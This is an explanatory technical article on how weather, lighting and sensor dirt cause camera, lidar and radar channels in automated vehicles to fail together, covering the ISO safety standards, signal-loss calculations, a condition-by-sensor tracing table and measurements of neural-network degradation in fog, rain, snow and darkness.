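# Weather, lighting and dirty sensors as common causes of failure in machine perception

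## Why redundant sensors and networks can fail together

Self-driving vehicles and driver-assistance systems use machine perception to find other road users. Cameras, lidars and radars collect data, and neural networks turn it into a list of objects and their positions. Every sensor and network sometimes misses something, so manufacturers install several and rely on the others when one fails. Weather, lighting and dirt make this backup less reliable because the same fog or low sun affects many sensors at once.

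Consider a car heading west on a winter afternoon. Two cameras look forward through the windscreen. Each feeds its own neural network on its own computer, and the two sets come from different suppliers. The sun stands a few degrees above the road, and a truck has stopped just below it. In both images the sky and the wet asphalt come out pure white, the truck's outline dissolves into the white, and neither network reports a truck. Nothing in the car is broken. (Glare figures, with fog and airborne dust, in the US safety regulator's investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance software.)

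Engineers call the second camera and network redundancy, meaning extra equipment that can do a job when the first fails. Each camera and its network form a channel, a sensor plus software that can turn the sensor's data into detections without the other channels. The low sun is a common cause, a single event or condition that makes two or more channels fail together. The term comes from general safety engineering. In the vocabulary that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes for car makers, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018), the cause of such a failure may be inside or outside the parts that fail.

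The usual argument for redundancy is a multiplication. Let A be the event that the first channel misses the truck, and B the event that the second one does. Then

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

This always holds. An engineer may replace the last term with plain P(B) only if the failures are independent, that is, if a miss by the first channel carries no information about the second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each channel misses one truck in 1,000. Multiplying gives one joint miss in a million. But if most of those misses happen in low sun, then a miss by the first channel is strong evidence that the sun is low, and the second channel's chance of missing the same truck may be one in two. The joint rate is then one in 2,000, which is 500 times worse than the multiplication promised. (A proper calculation has to split the driving by weather and light.)

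Comparing redundant channels does not reveal a fault that affects them all in the same way. ISO gives the example of two temperature sensors and a monitor that raises an alarm when their readings differ by 5 °C or more. If both sensors drift the same way, the difference stays small and the alarm does not go off. Similarly, comparing the outputs of two cameras reveals no error if both wrongly indicate an empty road.

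### What the sensors measure and what the networks do with it

An obvious response is to combine different kinds of sensors, so that one condition doesn't affect every channel in the same way. How well this can work depends on the physics of each sensor, which *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) describes for the three main types.

A camera is passive. Its lens gathers light that the sun, street lamps or headlights cast on the scene, a chip measures that light pixel by pixel, and a processor reconstructs the colours. The image is detailed enough to read a road sign, but it contains no distances, so software has to estimate them from geometry. A pixel that receives more light than it can register outputs its maximum value, so the detail there is lost before any network receives the image.

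A lidar supplies its own light, so it doesn't need daylight. Most lidars fire short laser pulses and time the echoes; others measure a shift in frequency. The distance is half the delay multiplied by the speed of light, so an object 100 metres away returns its echo after about 0.67 microseconds. As the beam sweeps across the scene, the echoes form a three-dimensional cloud of points. The beam has to pass twice through the air and anything in it.

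A radar sends radio waves, typically at 77 to 79 gigahertz, with a wavelength of about 4 millimetres. Software calculates the range from the echo's delay, the closing speed from the change in frequency caused by motion, and the direction from small differences between the signals at several antennas. Darkness does not affect radar, and Possenti and colleagues rate it as highly resilient to bad weather. However, its picture is coarse, and reflective surroundings can produce false detections known as ghost objects.

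A learned detector identifies the objects in these sensors' data. It is a neural network whose developers adjusted its internal numbers until its outputs matched the labels people had put on a large collection of example scenes. For each new image or point cloud, it outputs boxes, each with a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score, and software drops the boxes that score below a chosen threshold. An ordinary detector has no separate output for an unusable image. It outputs few or no boxes for a washed-out image, just as it does for an empty road. Networks can also share weaknesses. If two teams train their networks on collections with hardly any low-sun scenes, the networks may both fail in low sun, even if they run on separate computers.

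Researchers usually grade detectors by average precision, a score from 0 to 100 percent that penalises both missed and false objects. Precision is the share of reported boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that some box matches. Lowering the confidence threshold tends to raise recall and lower precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall. Suppose a scene has four cars, and a detector reports four boxes. Ranked from most to least confident, the first two are correct, the third is false and the fourth is correct, so one car is missed. Precision at the three correct boxes is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4. Each correct box adds a quarter to recall, so the score is (1 + 1 + 0.75) / 4, or about 69 percent. Without the false box it would be 75 percent.

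Benchmarks differ in how closely a box must overlap the real object and in how they smooth the curve, so scores from different benchmarks do not compare well. A more serious limitation for anyone assessing redundancy is that two detectors can each score 75 percent whether they miss the same cars or different ones.

Fusion means combining data from several sensors into one estimate of the surroundings. In late fusion, each channel produces its own list of objects, and software then merges the lists or takes a vote. In early fusion, one network takes in images and point clouds together. A network that needs both inputs is a single channel, even though it uses two sensors. If bad camera data cause the network to misread good lidar data, the lidar's contribution is lost too. Safety engineers call this a cascading failure, because one element's failure causes another to fail.

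*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives a worked example of late fusion in which camera, lidar and radar channels each check for an obstacle in the lane, and the car brakes hard when at least two of the three request it. The vote guards against missed objects and against phantom ones, since a single mistaken channel cannot stop the car. BMW's Personal Pilot L3 uses a somewhat more complicated version. The developers train the channels on independent datasets to make simultaneous failures less likely.

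Even so, the same framework lists a case in which radar and lidar, two of the three sensors, may both miss a stationary object at once because their software sometimes has difficulty telling it from the background. The example also assumes that the vote does not have to cope with extreme weather alone. A separate monitor has to recognise such weather and hand over to the driver or bring the car to a safe state, so that the car rarely meets the obstacle in extreme conditions.

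Sensors of different types also seldom duplicate each other completely; a radar, for example, cannot read the colour of a traffic light. In *On Perception Safety Requirements and Multi Sensor Systems for Automated Driving Systems*, Cassel, Bergenhem and colleagues (2020) introduced the term "incomplete redundancy" in an analysis of sensors whose data overlap only partly and whose performance changes with the environment. They add that a driver-assistance system may shut off after a failure because the driver can take over. From level 4 upwards, the vehicle must provide its own fallback, so it cannot rely on a driver to do this.

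### A broken part or an exceeded limit

Two ISO standards divide the safety work on such systems, and this division determines who checks for hazards such as low sun. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, the risk from electrical and electronic systems that malfunction. It centres on faults, which are abnormal conditions that can cause a part or a system to fail, such as a dead pixel, a software bug or a misaligned radar. The standard does not cover what ISO calls nominal performance, which is how well a system does its job when everything in it works as designed. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) points out that a car can therefore fully meet ISO 26262 and still cause accidents if the logic of its behaviour is wrong.

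ISO 21448 addresses that remainder under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). The standard uses the term "functional insufficiency" for a weakness that is always present in the system, such as a gap in the specification or a technical limit like a sensor's restricted range (ISO, 2022). A triggering condition is a circumstance in the world that exposes this weakness in a system whose parts all work as built. ISO gives the example of an emergency-braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the motorway.

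For the car in the winter sun, the weakness is the limited range of brightness that each camera can record. The triggering condition is the sun together with the truck, because according to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), the trigger for a missed object includes the object itself as well as circumstances such as bad weather. ISO uses the term "multiple-point functional insufficiency" for a weakness that leads to hazardous behaviour only in combination with weaknesses in other elements, and one triggering condition is enough to activate them all.

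Fog, glare and darkness thus belong under ISO 21448, where Possenti and colleagues also place environmental interference. The standard's predecessor (ISO, 2019) listed weather and glare among the categories to search for triggers, and gave the example of a rising sun ahead of the vehicle, which can impair a camera. It also described a common cause of failure, without using that term, in its example of a snowstorm that blinds all the perception sensors and leads to a request for the driver to take control.

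A manufacturer can exclude fog from the operational design domain, the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. A pilot can decide not to fly into a storm, but *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that an autonomous vehicle must itself, by default, avoid operating outside its domain. The vehicle therefore still needs some way to detect fog.

Both standards are under revision. As of December 2026, the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is still the published one. Its successor is in draft, and a twelve-week ballot on *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* opened on 14 October. The first edition of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, dates from 2022 and is also still the published one. Its revision entered the working-draft stage in July 2026. An assessor should cite the published editions and expect the clauses to change.

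Neither standard covers in much depth how a network learns. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), addresses this by extending ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI components and ISO 21448 to their insufficiencies. ISO marked the specification for revision in February 2026. According to the ISO draft of August 2024, it adds a causal model of errors in AI systems, a method for deriving safety requirements, and guidance on managing data, testing and monitoring in operation. A training set with too few low-sun scenes is the kind of problem it addresses. But it gives principles for building a safety argument, without detailed product requirements or the specifics of deep neural networks, and the developer has to decide how much low-sun data to include.

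### Dirt, water and the limits of a parts list

Mud, ice and water on a lens are hard to classify as either a fault or a triggering condition. Slush comes from the weather, and the camera behind it works as built, which points to a triggering condition under ISO 21448. But the film travels with the vehicle, outlasts the weather and blocks the same pixels in every frame until something removes it, much as a scratch on the lens would. The classification also depends on what caused the film or kept it there, even though the images may look alike. Slush that arrives faster than a working washer can clear it is a triggering condition. If the washer pump is dead, a fault has contributed, and mist inside a housing with a failed seal is entirely the result of a fault.

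The standards do not settle whether a blocked sensor is a failure or a functional insufficiency. ISO gives a sensor blocked by ice as an example under its definition of fallback, which covers both, but does not assign the ice to either. Its overview of scopes lists the effects of weather under both standards. Possenti and colleagues classify dirt, ice and condensation as environmental causes, but they acknowledge that they use "fault" more broadly than ISO does, and they have a separate category for causes that interact. If a company has one team per standard, the functional-safety engineers may find no broken part while the other team tests fog and glare with clean lenses, so responsibility for dirty lenses has to be assigned explicitly.

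ISO 26262 requires engineers to look for common causes in an analysis of dependent failures, but an analyst can read the standard correctly and still leave out fog. Although the definition of a common cause includes causes outside the affected parts, which would seem to cover fog, the part of the standard that contains the analysis excludes nominal performance. In the standard's vocabulary, a failure also has to result from a fault. A camera that misses a truck in fog has no fault, so the analyst can conclude that no failure occurred and that there is no dependence to examine.

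That leaves a search for shared hardware and software, such as a power supply, data connection, processor or code library. This search finds nothing for the two cameras in the winter sun, because wiring diagrams don't show the light ahead of the car. Finding nothing can do harm, because ISO 26262 allows engineers to lower the integrity level (the rigour a safety requirement demands) for redundant elements that are sufficiently independent. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* rejects this reduction for its own three channels because none of them meets the safety requirement by itself. It also notes that technical measures can often keep a hardware or software fault from spreading between channels, whereas different sensing principles reduce the shared influence of the surroundings without removing it. To find that influence, the analyst has to start from the environmental condition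 and trace its effect on each sensor.

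## Tracing each condition to every sensor it affects

An engineer can do this tracing in five steps, using a table with one row for each condition and one column for each sensor. A row that shows serious effects on several sensors indicates a possible common cause of failure.

1. List the conditions: fog, rain, spray, snow, dust, glare, darkness, and dirt or ice on the sensor. Include those outside the operational design domain, because the vehicle may meet them before it can stop.
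2. List every sensor by position as well as type. Low sun ahead affects a forward camera but not the one facing backwards, and a wiper clears the windscreen but not a lens on the door mirror.
3. Follow the light or radio energy from its source to the object, back through the air, through the lens or cover and onto the detector. Note what the condition does at each stage.
4. Enter four things in the cell: the physical mechanism, how severe the effect is, how long it lasts and how much of the view it covers.
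5. Read across each row, then consider which rows can occur together.

An entry such as "echo at 30 metres falls to 3 percent of its clear-air strength" can be used in a later calculation, unlike "Fog: poor". Duration matters because tracking software can keep track of an object through a half-second gap in detection, but not through an hour of fog. An effect can also outlast its cause. Possenti and colleagues, for example, list permanent damage to camera pixels from intense light, such as a lidar's laser. The location of the dirt affects coverage, since two cameras with mud on opposite halves of their lenses may together still cover the road, but leave a gap if the mud is on the same half.

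The severity can be calculated or measured, and *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (2024) explains the trade-off. A calculation of how weather affects the signal doesn't depend on the scenario or the hardware, but it covers only the primary effects. Measurements also capture the secondary effects, but they don't carry over to other sensors because nobody can tell whether the weather or the particular sensor caused the result. It makes sense to calculate first, correct the entry with tests of the actual sensor, and record whether the number in the cell was calculated or measured.

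### Fog

Fog is a cloud of water droplets less than a tenth of a millimetre across, typically about a hundred million of them per cubic metre (Hassen, 2006, *Indicators for the Signal Degradation and Optimization of Automotive Radar Sensors*). The droplets scatter visible and near-infrared light out of its path and absorb almost none of it. Each metre of fog removes the same fraction of the remaining light. The extinction coefficient, s, is this rate of loss per metre, and after a distance d the fraction exp(-s d) remains.

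A camera loses contrast for two reasons. Take a dark truck in front of the sky at the horizon, and let B be the brightness of the sky and T the brightness of the truck from close up. The fog dims the truck's own light to T × exp(-s d). The droplets also scatter daylight into the line of sight, which adds B × (1 - exp(-s d)). Subtracting the sum from B and dividing by B gives the contrast:

contrast at distance d = (B - T)/B × exp(-s d)

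The first factor is the contrast from close up, so contrast also falls as exp(-s d). Visibility, V, is the distance at which the contrast of a dark object against the sky falls to 5 percent. Setting exp(-s V) to 0.05 gives s V = 3.0, so

s = 3/V and V = 3/s.

A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so its echo falls as exp(-2 s d), in addition to the spreading loss that also occurs in clear air. The same value of s works reasonably well for cameras and lidar, because most fog droplets are larger than the wavelengths of visible light and of the usual lidar lasers.

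If the visibility is 50 metres, s is 0.06 per metre. For a truck 30 metres away, the camera keeps exp(-1.8), or about 17 percent, of the contrast. The lidar keeps exp(-3.6), or about 2.7 percent, of its clear-air signal.

These two percentages do not show that the camera works better in fog, because each sensor has its own detection threshold. For example, a lidar's clear-air echo from the truck at 30 metres might be 1,000 times stronger than the weakest echo it can detect. In this fog, the echo is still 27 times the minimum. At 60 metres, spreading alone reduces the clear-air echo to about 250 times the minimum, if the truck is wider than the beam, and the fog leaves 0.075 percent of that. The echo is then about a fifth of the minimum, and the lidar misses the truck. Because the echo weakens about 140-fold between 30 and 60 metres, the lidar has a fairly sharp range limit in fog.

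The constant 3 comes from defining visibility as the distance at which contrast falls to 5 percent. *All-Weather Automotive Perception* (El haddioui, Madini and colleagues, 2025) uses 3.912/V, which corresponds to a contrast of 2 percent. At the same visibility of 50 metres, this constant leaves the camera about 10 percent of its contrast at 30 metres and the lidar only 0.9 percent, a third of the earlier figure. Published losses also vary with the definition. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) puts the loss for a common type of lidar at about 35 decibels per kilometre when visibility is below 500 metres. At exactly 500 metres, the 2 percent definition gives 34 decibels per kilometre and the 5 percent definition gives 26. The table should therefore state the definition next to any visibility figure.

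(A decibel, or dB, is a unit for ratios of power. A loss of 3 dB is about a factor of 2, a loss of 10 dB is a factor of 10, and a loss of 20 dB is a factor of 100.)

Fog also adds unwanted light, because its droplets scatter some of the laser light straight back to the lidar. This backscatter is strongest from fog close to the sensor. In the 50-metre fog, extinction and spreading together weaken light returning from 30 metres about 700 times more than light returning from 5 metres. Fog at 5 metres can therefore produce as strong an echo as the truck even if it reflects only 1/700 as much of the light that reaches it.

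Backscatter can hide the truck in several ways. Some lidars report only the first or the strongest echo in each direction, and that echo may now come from the fog. The extra light also adds random noise, which can hide a weak echo, or it may briefly saturate the detector. Raising the detection threshold removes the false points but also removes faint real ones.

El haddioui and colleagues simulated lidar in fog by tracking packets of photons. Near-range backscatter increased as visibility fell, and was greater at 905 nanometres than at 1,550. A receiver with a narrower field of view collected less of it. When visibility was 100 to 300 metres, the lidar's signal fell below the combined noise and backscatter at a range of 60 to 70 metres.

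Fog barely weakens radar signals, because their wavelength of about 4 millimetres is far larger than the droplets. In the same simulation, with visibility at 100 metres, a 77-gigahertz radar signal lost less than 1 dB to fog on the trip to an object 200 metres away and back. A lidar pulse would lose about 68 dB on that trip according to the simulation's extinction formula, weakening it by a factor of roughly six million.

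### Rain, spray, snow and dust

Raindrops are much bigger than fog droplets, up to about 4 millimetres across, so the same mass of water blocks less light as rain than as fog. In 1-millimetre drops, it blocks a hundredth of the area that it would in 0.01-millimetre droplets. Radar is more affected by the larger drops because their size is comparable to its wavelength. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) notes that such drops scatter and weaken the signal significantly.

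Engineers usually calculate the radar loss with *Specific attenuation model for rain for use in prediction methods* (2005), from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates the use of radio. The loss per kilometre is a power law, k R^a, where R is the rain rate in millimetres per hour and k and a depend on the frequency. For the band just above 77 gigahertz, ITU's *Systems characteristics and compatibility of automotive radars* (2014) lists losses of about 4 dB per kilometre at 5 mm of rain per hour, 10 dB at 20 mm and 19 dB at 50 mm. Hassen's figures, from other studies, are almost the same.

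These losses are modest over the distances that matter to a car. Radar echoes fall with the fourth power of distance, and rain adds its loss on both legs, so the range in rain is

D = D0 × 10^(-2 g D/40),

where D0 is the range in clear air, g is the loss in dB per metre, and D has to be found by trial because it appears on both sides. ITU's example radar has a transmitter power of 10 milliwatts. Its parameters give a clear-air range of about 156 metres for a car and 66 metres for a pedestrian, who reflects only about 3 percent as much. In rain of 50 millimetres per hour, a downpour, the ranges fall to about 120 and 58 metres.

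That calculation leaves out the echo from the rain. According to Hassen's figures, each cubic metre of air in such a downpour reflects as much as a target of 0.01 square metres. The ITU's figure for a pedestrian is 0.0316 square metres, so about three cubic metres of rain produce an equally strong echo. A radar that cannot separate the two by position or speed may fail to detect the pedestrian even at distances well under 58 metres.

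Spray is harder to quantify. The tyres of the vehicle ahead throw it up, so it comes and goes within seconds and covers only the part of the view where that vehicle is. Cameras record a white cloud, and lidars receive strong backscatter when the cloud is close. The sources disagree about radar. Hassen lists a loss of 0.1 dB per metre, or 1 dB each way through a 10-metre plume, and an echo as strong as that of a downpour. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) cites a test that found no backscatter and no loss large enough to prevent detection, because the droplets were mostly small. It adds that the result probably depends on the tyres, the shape of the vehicle and the amount of water on the road. The cell should hold a range until someone has tested the actual sensor behind a truck on a wet motorway.

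Snow affects cameras and lidars much as fog does, but single flakes close to the sensor also show up as bright specks or false points. Its effect on radar depends on how much liquid water it contains, since ice weakens the signal far less than water. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* estimates that a radar signal loses about 6 dB per kilometre in snowfall of 10 millimetres per hour, which is heavy enough to bring visibility below 100 metres. At a visibility of 100 metres, a lidar echo from an object 50 metres away falls to 5 percent of its clear-air strength, while the radar echo from the same object keeps 87 percent at a loss of 6 dB per kilometre.

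The fog formulas also apply to airborne dust, using the visibility in the dust. A dust cloud can last a few seconds behind a passing car on a dirt road, or hours in a dust storm. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* reports that dust has little or no effect on radar.

### Glare and darkness

Glare can saturate a camera image, which is how it hid the truck from the car in the winter sun. The camera can shorten its exposure to reduce saturation, but then the shaded side of a truck may come out uniformly black.

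The other is stray light. Some of the sunlight bounces between the surfaces of the lens, or scatters off scratches and grime on the windscreen, and lands on the wrong parts of the chip. This produces bright spots and a veil of light over the whole picture. The veil lowers the contrast because it adds the same amount to dark and bright areas. In an invented example, the road has a brightness of 100 and a dark car on it 20, a contrast of 80 percent. A veil of 300 raises them to 400 and 320, and the contrast drops to 20 percent. Stray light can therefore hide objects that are far from the sun in the image.

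Glare from oncoming headlights lasts for seconds, but glare from low sun can last as long as the road keeps its direction, and it affects every camera facing the sun. Low sun does not affect radar and hardly affects lidar, although sunlight includes the laser's wavelength and adds some noise in the few directions close to the sun.

In darkness, too little light reaches the camera. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that collects N of them on average varies by about the square root of N from one exposure to the next. The variation is 1 percent with 10,000 photons but 10 percent with 100, which is enough to hide a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark hedge. Amplifying the signal also amplifies the noise.

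A longer exposure collects more photons but blurs anything that moves across the image. If a car turns at 20 degrees per second while its camera exposes for 30 milliseconds, the view sweeps through 0.6 degrees. At 20 pixels per degree, that is a smear of 12 pixels, nearly the width of a pedestrian half a metre wide and 40 metres away, who spans about 14 pixels.

Night affects some of a vehicle's cameras more than others. Headlights illuminate the scene for the forward cameras, but the side cameras often have only street lamps or no light at all. Lidar and radar work as well at night as during the day.

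### Water, ice and dirt on the sensor

A raindrop on a windscreen or lens acts as a small extra lens. The camera focuses far beyond it, so the drop appears as a blurred patch in which the scene is distorted or missing. A speck of mud makes a dark patch larger than the speck, with softer edges. Condensation dulls the whole image, and wipers can't reach it if it forms inside the housing.

A lidar's light passes through any dirt on its window twice, once going out and once coming back, so dirt that lets half the light through leaves a quarter of the signal. Hassen explains that a water film has little effect because water is transparent at lidar wavelengths, whereas dry snow, grit and dirt can reduce the sensor's sensitivity. This holds for laser wavelengths up to about 1,000 nanometres, but water absorbs noticeably more at 1,550 nanometres, which some newer lidars use. Even where water absorbs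 little light, separate drops can bend the beam away from its target.

Radar, by contrast, is affected little by dry dirt but strongly by water. Water molecules have a positive and a negative end, so a passing radio wave turns them back and forth. At 77 gigahertz, their motion lags behind the wave, and much of the wave's energy becomes heat. A film of water also reflects part of the signal back. In ice, the molecules sit in a rigid lattice and can hardly turn, so the wave passes through with little loss.

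Several teams have calculated or measured these losses at around 77 gigahertz. Chen (2016), in *Millimetre wave propagation and scattering phenomena for automotive radar*, calculated the losses for the thinnest and thickest water films in the table below, on a plastic cover 4 millimetres thick. The figure for the 0.4-millimetre film comes from Ehrnsperger, Siart and colleagues (2019), who found in *Signal degradation through sediments on safety-critical radar sensors* that each further millimetre adds another 28.4 dB of loss. Their formula gives 17.9 dB for Chen's thickest film, close to Chen's 17.5 dB. The ice figure is Hassen's. Halmstad University and Volvo Cars measured the values for dust and mud in *Effects of Dust and Moisture Surface Contaminants on Automotive Radar Sensor Frequencies* (2025).

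That study also explains how to convert the loss into a reduction in range. The signal crosses the layer on the way out and on the way back, so a one-way loss of 6 dB halves the range. In general, a one-way loss of L dB multiplies the range by 10^(-L/20).

| Layer on the radar's cover | Loss each way | Range left |
|---|---|---|
| Ice, 0.5 mm | 2 dB | 79% |
| Dry dust, thick layer | up to 3 dB | 71% or more |
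| Water, 0.085 mm | 6.1 dB | 50% |
| Water, 0.4 mm | 14.8 dB | 18% |
| Water, 0.51 mm | 17.5 dB | 13% |
| Wet mud | 10 to over 20 dB | 32% to under 10% |

(For dust, the Halmstad and Volvo study itself puts the loss of range at 10 percent, but its own rule gives 29 percent for 3 dB. So thick a layer would in any case be unlikely to stay on an upright surface.)

The film that halves the range is as thick as one sheet of wet tissue paper, which Chen used to hold the water in laboratory tests. For ITU's example radar, a downpour cuts the range at which it can detect a car from 156 to 120 metres, while 0.4 millimetres of water on the cover cuts it to about 28. An engineer who accounts only for signal loss in the air will therefore rate rain as a minor problem for radar, and may be badly wrong. Heavier rain also leaves a thicker film on the cover, so both losses increase together. The amount of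 water that stays on the cover depends on the cover's shape and coating and on the airflow, and has to be measured in tests on the vehicle.

Mud weakens a radar signal less as it dries. The Halmstad and Volvo researchers coated a plate with mud, put it in front of a radar and simulated a target 30 metres away. Fresh mud weakened the returning signal by 16.5 dB. The loss fell to 10.9 dB after five minutes in an oven at 42 °C, and to 7 dB after ten. These round-trip losses leave the radar with 39, 53 and 67 percent of the range it has with a clean plate. The cell for mud should therefore hold a wet and a dry value, and its duration runs until the mud dries or is removed.

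Ice also needs two values, one for frozen ice and one for thawing ice. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* says an ice cover has no impact, which slightly understates the effect, given Hassen's 2 dB. Ehrnsperger and colleagues warn that ice of uneven thickness can also distort the radar's beam, and that thawing ice does much more harm than frozen ice because it leaves a film of water. A heater that melts the ice may therefore make the radar perform worse until the water runs off.

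### Reading across the rows

The table below is a starting point for a car with cameras, lidar and radar. Its severity ratings follow from the mechanisms above, and an engineer should replace them with numbers for the actual sensors. The table has one column for each type of sensor, but a working version needs one for each sensor and position.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
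| Fog | Scattering lowers contrast. High; minutes to hours; whole view, worst far away | Two-way loss and backscatter. High; minutes to hours; whole view, worst far away | Droplets much smaller than the wavelength. Very low; minutes to hours; whole view |
| Rain | Lower contrast, drops on the glass. Medium; minutes to hours; whole view, with blurred patches | Two-way loss, false near echoes. Medium; minutes to hours; whole view | Loss and echoes in the air, film on the cover. Low to high; until the film is gone; whole view |
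| Spray | White cloud, dirty water on the glass. High; seconds at a time; around the vehicle ahead | Strong backscatter. High; seconds at a time; around the vehicle ahead | Some loss, possible false echoes. Low but uncertain; seconds at a time; around the vehicle ahead |
| Snow | Lower contrast, flakes in front of objects. High if heavy; minutes to hours; whole view | Two-way loss, echoes from flakes. High if heavy; minutes to hours; whole view | Absorption by liquid water. Low if dry, more if wet; minutes to hours; whole view |
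| Dust | Scattering lowers contrast. Low to high; seconds to hours; one cloud or the whole view | Two-way loss and backscatter. Low to high; seconds to hours; one cloud or the whole view | Little or no effect; seconds to hours; one cloud or the whole view |
| Glare | Saturation and stray light. High; seconds to many minutes; cameras that face the source | Added noise from direct sun. Low; minutes; a few directions | None |
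| Darkness | Few photons, noise and blur. High; hours; everything outside the headlight beams | None | None |
| Dirt or ice on the sensor | Blocked or bent light. Low to total; until cleaned or melted; fixed patches up to the whole view | Light blocked on both passes. Low to total; until cleaned or melted; fixed patches up to the whole view | Absorption by water in the layer. Low if dry, high if wet; until dry or cleaned; usually the whole view |

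Glare and darkness mainly affect the cameras, and sun from ahead affects only the forward-facing ones. Fog, heavy snow and thick dust affect every sensor that uses light. A car with two cameras and a lidar has three channels, but in dense fog all three lose range for the same reason.

The last row is the only one in which all three types of sensor can fail completely. For example, on a salted road just below 0 °C, tyres throw up a spray of water, salt and grit that partly freezes across the whole front of the car, blocking the camera lens and the lidar window. The effect on the radar depends on whether the layer is hard ice or wet slush, which a difference of a few degrees can determine. The radar keeps about four fifths of its range behind half a millimetre of hard ice, but may lose most of it if the layer is wet slush.

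A camera and a lidar in the same housing near the bumper collect the same dirt at the same time, even though they work on different principles. Moving one of them behind the windscreen, where a wiper clears the glass in front of it, makes it less likely that dirt will block both at once.

### Conditions that arrive together

Eight conditions make 28 pairs and 56 groups of three. Some of these are impossible or harmless, but others are worse than the rows for the individual conditions show. Possenti and colleagues found that earlier work had considered such combinations only marginally, so an engineer has to work out the effects of most of them from the mechanisms.

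On a rainy night, a car's camera may have to detect a pedestrian in dark clothes at the edge of the road while facing oncoming headlights. Little light reaches the camera from the pedestrian, so it uses a long exposure, and the headlights saturate a larger part of the image than they would in a short exposure. Drops on the windscreen spread the headlight beams into streaks and haze. The wet road reflects the oncoming lights towards the camera but reflects the car's own headlights away from the car, so the road surface looks darker.

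Several of these effects multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rain in the air leaves 60 percent of the pedestrian's contrast, stray light leaves 40 percent, and the network needs 30 percent to detect the pedestrian. The network would still detect the pedestrian under either condition alone, but together they leave 60 percent of 40 percent, or 24 percent, and it misses the pedestrian. Noise from the darkness may also raise the contrast the network needs. An engineer who enters only the worse of the two severities for the combination gets 40 percent and wrongly concludes that the camera still works.

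The lidar does better here because neither the darkness nor the headlights affect it, but the rain weakens its echoes and a wet road reflects much of its light away. Any film that has formed on the radar's cover can weaken its signal. So a combination of conditions that looks like a camera problem can weaken all three types of sensor, for different reasons.

Fog can weaken a camera's signal more at night than by day. By day, light from the truck crosses the fog once. When the car's own headlights are the only source, the light has to go out and back, as a lidar's does, so the useful signal falls as exp(-2 s d). At 30 metres in the 50-metre fog, 2.7 percent of the signal remains instead of 17. The droplets also scatter headlight back into the lens, which is why drivers dip their headlights in fog. Both mechanisms also affect lidar, so the two sensors' losses are even more alike than by day.

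The first combinations to enter are those with a shared cause. Rain brings spray, wet sensor covers and often dim light. Low sun is most harmful when the windscreen is dirty or the road is wet, and a winter thaw brings slush, salt and fog within the same hour. Each combination should have its own row, with values for the conditions together and not just separately.

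## Measuring how camera networks degrade together

The tracing table records how weather, light and dirt affect the signal that reaches each sensor. For cameras, the next step is to measure what the neural networks can still detect in the image. A second network on the same camera may detect an object that the first one missed, but not if the image no longer contains it.

Take the truck below the winter sun, and suppose the camera records the same white pixels whether or not the truck is there. Any network then gives the same output in both cases. If, over many such scenes, it reports a truck in 1 of 1,000 images of an empty road, it also reports one in only 1 of 1,000 images taken with a truck ahead. For images like these,

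miss rate = 1 - false-alarm rate.

This network misses 99.9 percent of the trucks. A second network with the same false-alarm rate also misses 99.9 percent, so both miss the same truck at least 99.8 percent of the time. The formula assumes nothing about how the networks work, so using a different supplier, design or computer doesn't help.

Adding a neighbouring camera helps a little, because it collects its own photons, which adds some information in the dark, and dirt may cover a different part of its lens. But fog and low sun affect both cameras almost equally. A second camera can also make things worse if the software needs both. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) tested two detectors that use a pair of cameras, and the failure of one camera severely reduced the performance of both detectors.

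Networks also miss objects that are still visible in an image when the image doesn't resemble the ones they were trained on. A person may find the truck in a foggy picture that a network trained only on clear days misses. Unfamiliar images are therefore also a common cause of failure, but training can reduce their effect. An engineer who confuses lost information with unfamiliarity may spend a year collecting foggy images that cannot help, or add a sensor when retraining would have been enough.

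### Telling lost information from unfamiliar images

One test is to retrain the network on images taken in the condition and measure how much of the lost score it regains. *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) provides a suitable dataset of 4,006 real images from Switzerland, about a thousand each in fog, at night, in rain and in snow. Each image comes with a picture of the same place in clear daylight. The task is segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel to one of 19 classes such as road, car or person. The score for each class is the number of pixels that both the network and the human labels assign to it, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. The overall score is the average across classes.

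The network HRNet was trained on Cityscapes, a collection of clear-weather street scenes, and scored 80.4 percent there but only 35.3 percent on ACDC. After training on ACDC's 1,600 training images, HRNet scored 75.0 percent on ACDC.

| HRNet's score on ACDC | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clear weather | 38.4% | 20.6% | 44.8% | 35.1% |
| Trained on all four conditions | 74.7% | 65.3% | 77.7% | 76.3% |

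Most of the original loss therefore came from the network's unfamiliarity with the weather, and to some extent with the camera and the places. A score that recovers proves that the information was in the image, but a score that stays low doesn't show whether the information is gone or the network needed more examples.

Another test is to ask people to label the same image. ACDC's annotators first labelled each image on its own and left blank whatever they could not identify with certainty. Then they looked at the clear-weather picture and the original video, filled in the gaps and corrected their mistakes. Sakaridis and colleagues treat a pixel as unreadable if its label changed between the two stages. They also rescored several networks as if each had correctly left the unreadable regions unlabelled. DeepLabv3+'s score rose by 7.9 points at night, 4.4 in fog and 1.5 in both rain and snow.

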